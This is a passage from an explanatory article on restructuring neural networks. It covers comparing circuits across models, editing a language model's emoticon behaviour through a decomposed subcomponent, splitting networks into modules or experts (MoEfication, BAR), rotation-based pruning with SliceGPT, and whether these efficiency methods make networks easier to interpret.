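On the number lists, the score separated networks that accuracy could not. Networks with the same algorithm scored high even when their architectures and weights differed, as they would after refactoring. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves, but only 0.01 against the two counting algorithms.

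Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the task of naming the right one of two people in a sentence. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. On this task, researchers might therefore be able to study Pythia 160M instead of the 2.8-billion-parameter version. A few pairs from different families scored higher, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

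Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. GPT-2's next-token prediction scored 0.48 against its identification of parts of speech, higher than the average score among four ways of sorting a list. The test also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. Sun and Toneva took this from earlier circuit studies for the task with two people, and found the circuit for parts of speech themselves with an existing method. If any of these circuits left out parts that matter, as lenient pruning did in the princess example, some of the supposedly equivalent variants may compute the answer differently.

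## Are restructured networks easier to change or cheaper to run?

Rewriting a network and checking that it still matches the original takes a lot of work. People hope this work will help them understand the network better and also bring practical benefits. A network made of separate parts should be easier to change, because one can alter a part and leave the rest alone. It might also use less compute, if the computer can skip or delete parts that contribute little.

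### Changing one subcomponent by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues tried a change of this kind on the 67-million-parameter language model they had decomposed with VPD. They wanted the model to end every emoticon with "o", so that `:)` would become `:o`. They couldn't make "o" likely after every colon, because colons have many other uses. The edit had to rely on whatever the model already computes to distinguish colons in emoticons from other colons.

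Six subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to the first character of an emoticon and barely respond to the same character elsewhere. The researchers picked one of them. They kept its read direction $v$ and replaced its write direction $u$, so the matrix became

$$W' = W - \left(u + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\right)v^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o" in the model's final matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The new write direction has a minus sign because $v\cdot x$, the subcomponent's reading of the matrix's input $x$, happens to be negative on emoticons. For example, with $\alpha = 3$ and $v\cdot x = -4$, the edited subcomponent writes $-3 \times -4 = 12$ units towards "o". The edit has no effect where $v\cdot x$ is 0.

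This is a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, like a ROME edit. ROME has to calculate a read direction from the subject's key, but here the decomposition already provides one that picks out emoticons.

The researchers measured off-target effects in two ways, both based on how far the edited model's predictions diverge from the original's:

- The surrounding divergence covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 after each token where the model needs the subcomponent.
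- The global divergence covers text from the whole dataset, leaving out the tokens where the model needs the subcomponent.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and common method that trains a small low-rank matrix and adds it to the existing weights. Each training example was an emoticon's first token with its 20 neighbours on either side. Training minimised

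$$-\log p(\text{o}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $p(\text{o})$ is the probability of "o" after the emoticon's first token, and the second term penalises changed predictions on the neighbours.

Compared with the hand edit, LoRA trained on only 10 examples had a better trade-off between producing "o" and disturbing the surrounding text, but a worse one across the whole dataset. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures.

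Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also say that this was the first editing technique they tried. The model's last layer comes after the edited one and may turn the added vector into side effects, so a write direction that has little effect on that layer might work better. The edit also leaves the other five emoticon subcomponents unchanged, so it probably overpowers part of the old mechanism instead of replacing all of it.

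VPD gave the LoRA training some help, since the researchers used the subcomponent to find the examples. A person could have collected the emoticon examples, but for a behaviour that is hard to label, a decomposition might be more useful for finding training data than for editing by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest combining the two methods by restricting LoRA to the read or write directions of chosen subcomponents. Decomposing the model takes a lot of compute for one edit, though they think that decomposing it on only a relevant subset of text might take much less.

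### Classifiers with one module per class

Software engineers set a stricter test of modularity, which is whether one can remove part of a network and use it elsewhere. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), by a software engineering lab, summarizes several years of work on this. The lab's method splits a trained classifier into one module per class. A module for the digit 7, for example, only has to decide whether an image is a 7.

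In 2020 the lab reported that it could reuse and swap such modules without retraining and match the original network's accuracy. In 2022 it extended the method to convolutional networks, which process images, and in 2023 to recurrent networks. Adding a module to a recurrent translation model can give it a new language. The lab also thinks the method could help with repairs, since an engineer could trace a fault to one module and replace it.

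Matching the original network's accuracy on the same classes is weak evidence of a clean split. Accuracy after recombining modules from different networks is better evidence, because the modules have to work together without having been trained together. Suppose most modules in a digit classifier give scores between 0 and 1, but a borrowed module for 7 gives scores between 0 and 10. If the highest score wins, the combined classifier will often label other digits as 7. A successful swap at least rules out that kind of mismatch.

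Splitting a network into separate modules can also increase the computation needed to run it. Lee and colleagues divided a small language model into 14 components, each half the size of the original. If computation is proportional to the number of units, running all 14 takes about seven times as much as running the original. The division can still save work for someone who needs to analyse only one component. Lee and colleagues report that formal verification scaled much better on the components than on the whole model when the division met their conditions.

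These modules are all based on classes or languages, which a general language model doesn't have in the same sense. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) instead adds modules to a language model for chosen domains. Its method, BAR, replaces each MLP layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to some of them. One expert, the anchor, is a frozen copy of the model's MLP layer. Each of the others is trained on one domain, starting from that layer as it was before the training that shaped the finished model's behaviour.

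This makes a model easier to extend, because a developer can train an expert on a new domain without changing the anchor. But it doesn't divide up the model's existing knowledge, which all stays in the anchor and in the attention layers that every expert shares. Those parts are no easier to read or edit than before.

### Running only some of a layer's neurons

A network built from experts also takes less computation to run, because the computer skips the experts that the router doesn't choose. Developers normally train these mixture-of-experts models with experts from the start, but in *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) converted ordinary trained models into this form.

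The method works because most neurons are idle most of the time. In T5-Large language models (700 million parameters) fine-tuned on particular tasks, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the MLP neurons. Skipping an idle neuron doesn't change the result, but it is hard to know which neurons will be idle without first computing all of them.

Zhang and colleagues first group neurons that tend to be active together. They run the model on training data and, for every pair of neurons $n$ and $m$, add up the products of their activations:

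$$\text{co-activation}(n,m) = \sum_x h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

A product is above zero only if both neurons are on. A graph-partitioning algorithm then divides the layer into equal groups so that strongly linked neurons mostly end up together. Each group has 32 neurons, so a layer of T5-Large with 4,096 neurons becomes 128 experts. This only reorders the neurons, so it is an exact refactoring. The output of the layer, when only the experts in a set $S$ run, is

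$$F_S(x) = \sum_{i\in S} \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1^i + b_1^i)\,W_2^i + b_2$$

where $W_1^i$ and $W_2^i$ are expert $i$'s share of the layer's two weight matrices. If $S$ contains every expert, this is the original layer. To choose a smaller set, they train a small network, the router, to predict the total activation in each expert from the layer's input $x$, and they run the experts with the highest predictions.

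For example, suppose four neurons have activations of 3, 0, 2 and 0 on some input. Running a single expert gives the exact output if it contains the first and third neurons, but misses the third neuron's contribution if it contains the first and second.

The table gives T5-Large's accuracy when it runs 20% of its MLP neurons. The tasks are classifying a sentence as positive or negative (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and reading comprehension (RACE). Choosing experts "with hindsight" means computing every activation first, which saves no computation but gives an idea of how well a perfect router would do.

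| Grouping of neurons | Choice of experts | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All neurons run | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| By co-activation | Trained router | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| By co-activation | With hindsight | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Random | With hindsight | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |

The last row weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the layers are naturally mixtures of experts. With the best choice of experts, even random groups of neurons come within about two percentage points of the original model. Most of the saving must therefore come from the neurons being idle, whether or not they form natural groups. Grouping by co-activation does make routing easier, and with a trained router it adds four points on RACE.

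Their estimates of the saving in arithmetic fit a simple formula. If the MLP layers do two-thirds of a model's work, and the model runs a fraction $r$ of their neurons, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 r}$$

Running a quarter of the neurons should double the speed. The speedup can't exceed 3, however small the fraction $r$ of neurons run, because attention takes as much computation as before. At one quarter, the measured speedup on a CPU was 1.98, close to the predicted 2. On a GPU it was only 1.20, because the chip couldn't run the experts' separate calculations in parallel as easily.

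Larger models had a larger share of idle neurons. The version of T5 with 3 billion parameters kept nearly 98% of its accuracy on SST-2 and MNLI with a tenth of its neurons, while the version with 60 million parameters needed 30% to 40% of its neurons. All these models are old, and the tasks have short answers, so the results don't show how much removing neurons would harm a current model's writing.

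Many models don't use ReLU, and their neurons rarely output exactly zero. To convert BERT-Large, Zhang and colleagues had to swap its activation function for ReLU and train it for another 400 steps, which lowered accuracy on SST-2 from 93.5% to 93.1%. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) describes a way to convert models without training if they have gated layers, in which one set of activations multiplies another. The method puts the neurons that are active on nearly all inputs into a shared expert that always runs, and clusters the rest by which inputs activate them. *MLPMoE* (2025) describes a way to split layers into branches without training or even sample data. The branches' outputs add up to the original layer's output, but the split only reduces computation if some branches don't run.

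### Rotating a network and deleting directions

MoEfication keeps all the weights and skips some of them on each input. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) deletes weights permanently. Removing even a few of the columns with the smallest weights ruined the model's predictions, so SliceGPT rotates the network first.

Because of the residual stream's rotation symmetry, this step by itself doesn't change the outputs. If $Q$ is the rotation, the new matrices are

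$$W_{\text{embed}}Q, \qquad Q^\top W_{\text{in}}, \qquad W_{\text{out}}Q, \qquad Q^\top W_{\text{head}}$$

for the embedding, the input and output of each layer, and the final matrix. Between layers, the network divides each vector by its length. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it passes through this step unaffected. Some models also subtract the average of the vector's coordinates there, and Ashkboos and colleagues fold that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices first.

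They choose the rotation by principal component analysis. They run sample text through the model, collect the vectors $X$ between layers, and set $Q$ to the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, sorted by how large the vectors in $X$ are along each direction, largest first. They then delete the last directions, which removes rows from some matrices and columns from others.

Suppose a model has two coordinates that are always nearly equal, as in the vector $(3, 2.8)$. Deleting either coordinate would lose a lot. Rotating the vector 45 degrees clockwise gives about $(4.10, -0.14)$. Deleting the second coordinate now loses little, since rotating back gives about $(2.9, 2.9)$.

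The best directions differed from layer to layer, so each layer needs its own rotation. Moving the residual stream from one rotation to the next requires an extra matrix that can't be merged into the existing ones. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) lists these extra matrices as a limitation of such methods.

Even with the extra matrices, the sliced models use less GPU time. With a quarter of its directions deleted, Llama 2 70B needed three GPUs instead of four and took 110 milliseconds per token instead of 125, so total GPU time fell by about a third. It kept 96% of its average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, and 99% after a little further training, which helped most when the training text resembled the test questions.

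Text prediction worsened more. The table below gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. The last column gives the perplexity of the next smaller model the researchers tested from the same family, with nothing deleted.

| Model | Original | A quarter of directions deleted | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 10.12 | 10.94 | 10.85 (6.7B) |
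| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.68 | 9.56 (30B) |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 6.30 | 5.47 (7B) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.88 (13B) |

In three of the four rows, the smaller original predicts text better than the sliced model, even though the sliced model is still much larger. The exception is Llama 2 70B, but with 30% of the directions deleted, its perplexity rises to 5.05, worse than the 13-billion-parameter model's. Ashkboos and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models beat sliced ones of similar size for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they expect this to change. Slicing is most useful when no suitable smaller model exists, since it takes only a few hours on one GPU.

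Later methods use the same freedom to rotate but choose the rotation for other purposes. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) looks for rotations that make the weights easy to approximate with compact, structured matrices, and treats SliceGPT as a special case. *La RoSA* (2025) and *TopK-Guided* (2026) keep all the directions and skip small activations as the model runs. *TopK-Guided* points out that rotation alone doesn't reduce the number of operations. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to a newer way of shrinking the residual stream.

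### Does a cheaper network become easier to read?

Neither the MoEfication paper nor the SliceGPT paper tests whether people can understand the resulting parts. The nearest thing to such a test is Zhang and colleagues' study of which experts run in the smallest T5 model on SST-2. Some experts ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. In the last layer they studied, the inputs that activated a rarely used expert resembled each other more than they resembled other experts' inputs. There was almost no such difference for the most used experts.

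Rare experts may therefore have something like a specialty, but nobody tried to identify it. Researchers could use the intruder test that Bushnaq and colleagues used on subcomponents, in which a language model has to find the odd text out. They would need to compare the experts with random groups of neurons, because the accuracy results show that a division can be useful without being natural. The experts might score poorly, since each has exactly 32 neurons because equal sizes suit the hardware, and the model's skills may not come in equal sizes. *MLPMoE* also describes the clusters of neurons that fire together as "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

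SliceGPT is even less likely to help a reader, because it uses principal components, which are perpendicular, while concepts in superposition are not. Take the earlier example of three concepts stored in two dimensions as $(1,0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If they occur equally often and one at a time, the activations are equally strong in every direction, so principal component analysis does not favor any pair of axes. Deleting the second coordinate leaves 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which makes the last two concepts identical. More generally, storing the same concepts in fewer dimensions makes them overlap more.

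Different efficiency methods can also favour different rotations. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) rotates weights to concentrate their importance in a few places, so that the rest can be deleted. Two earlier methods it describes, QuaRot and SpinQuant, rotate weights to spread out unusually large values, because evenly sized numbers are easier to store with few bits. Such a rotation would take a concept that lined up with one coordinate and scatter it over many, making it harder to find. These methods choose rotations to make weights easier to delete or to store with few bits, and any effect on readability is accidental.

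*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) turns a model's experts back into one ordinary layer. It ranks the experts by importance, keeps the best, and can average the weights of several into one. If two experts had separate jobs that a person could identify, averaging their weights would produce neurons that do some of both.

Methods designed for legibility tend to increase computation instead of reducing it. Weight-sparse models, for example, need far more computation than dense ones of the same ability. In VPD's decomposition, a model needs only a small fraction of its subcomponents on any one token, but the importance network reads activations from every layer, so one has to run the whole model before knowing which subcomponents it could have skipped. A MoEfication router avoids this by using only the layer's input, but it sometimes chooses the wrong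 experts.

Efficiency and legibility both improve when few parts of a network matter on any one input, because there is less to run and less to read. But hardware runs most efficiently on large, dense blocks of equal size, which may each mix several jobs. A reader would rather have many small parts that each do one thing, even if most of the weights are zeros. The pressure to cut running costs is therefore unlikely to make networks legible by itself.
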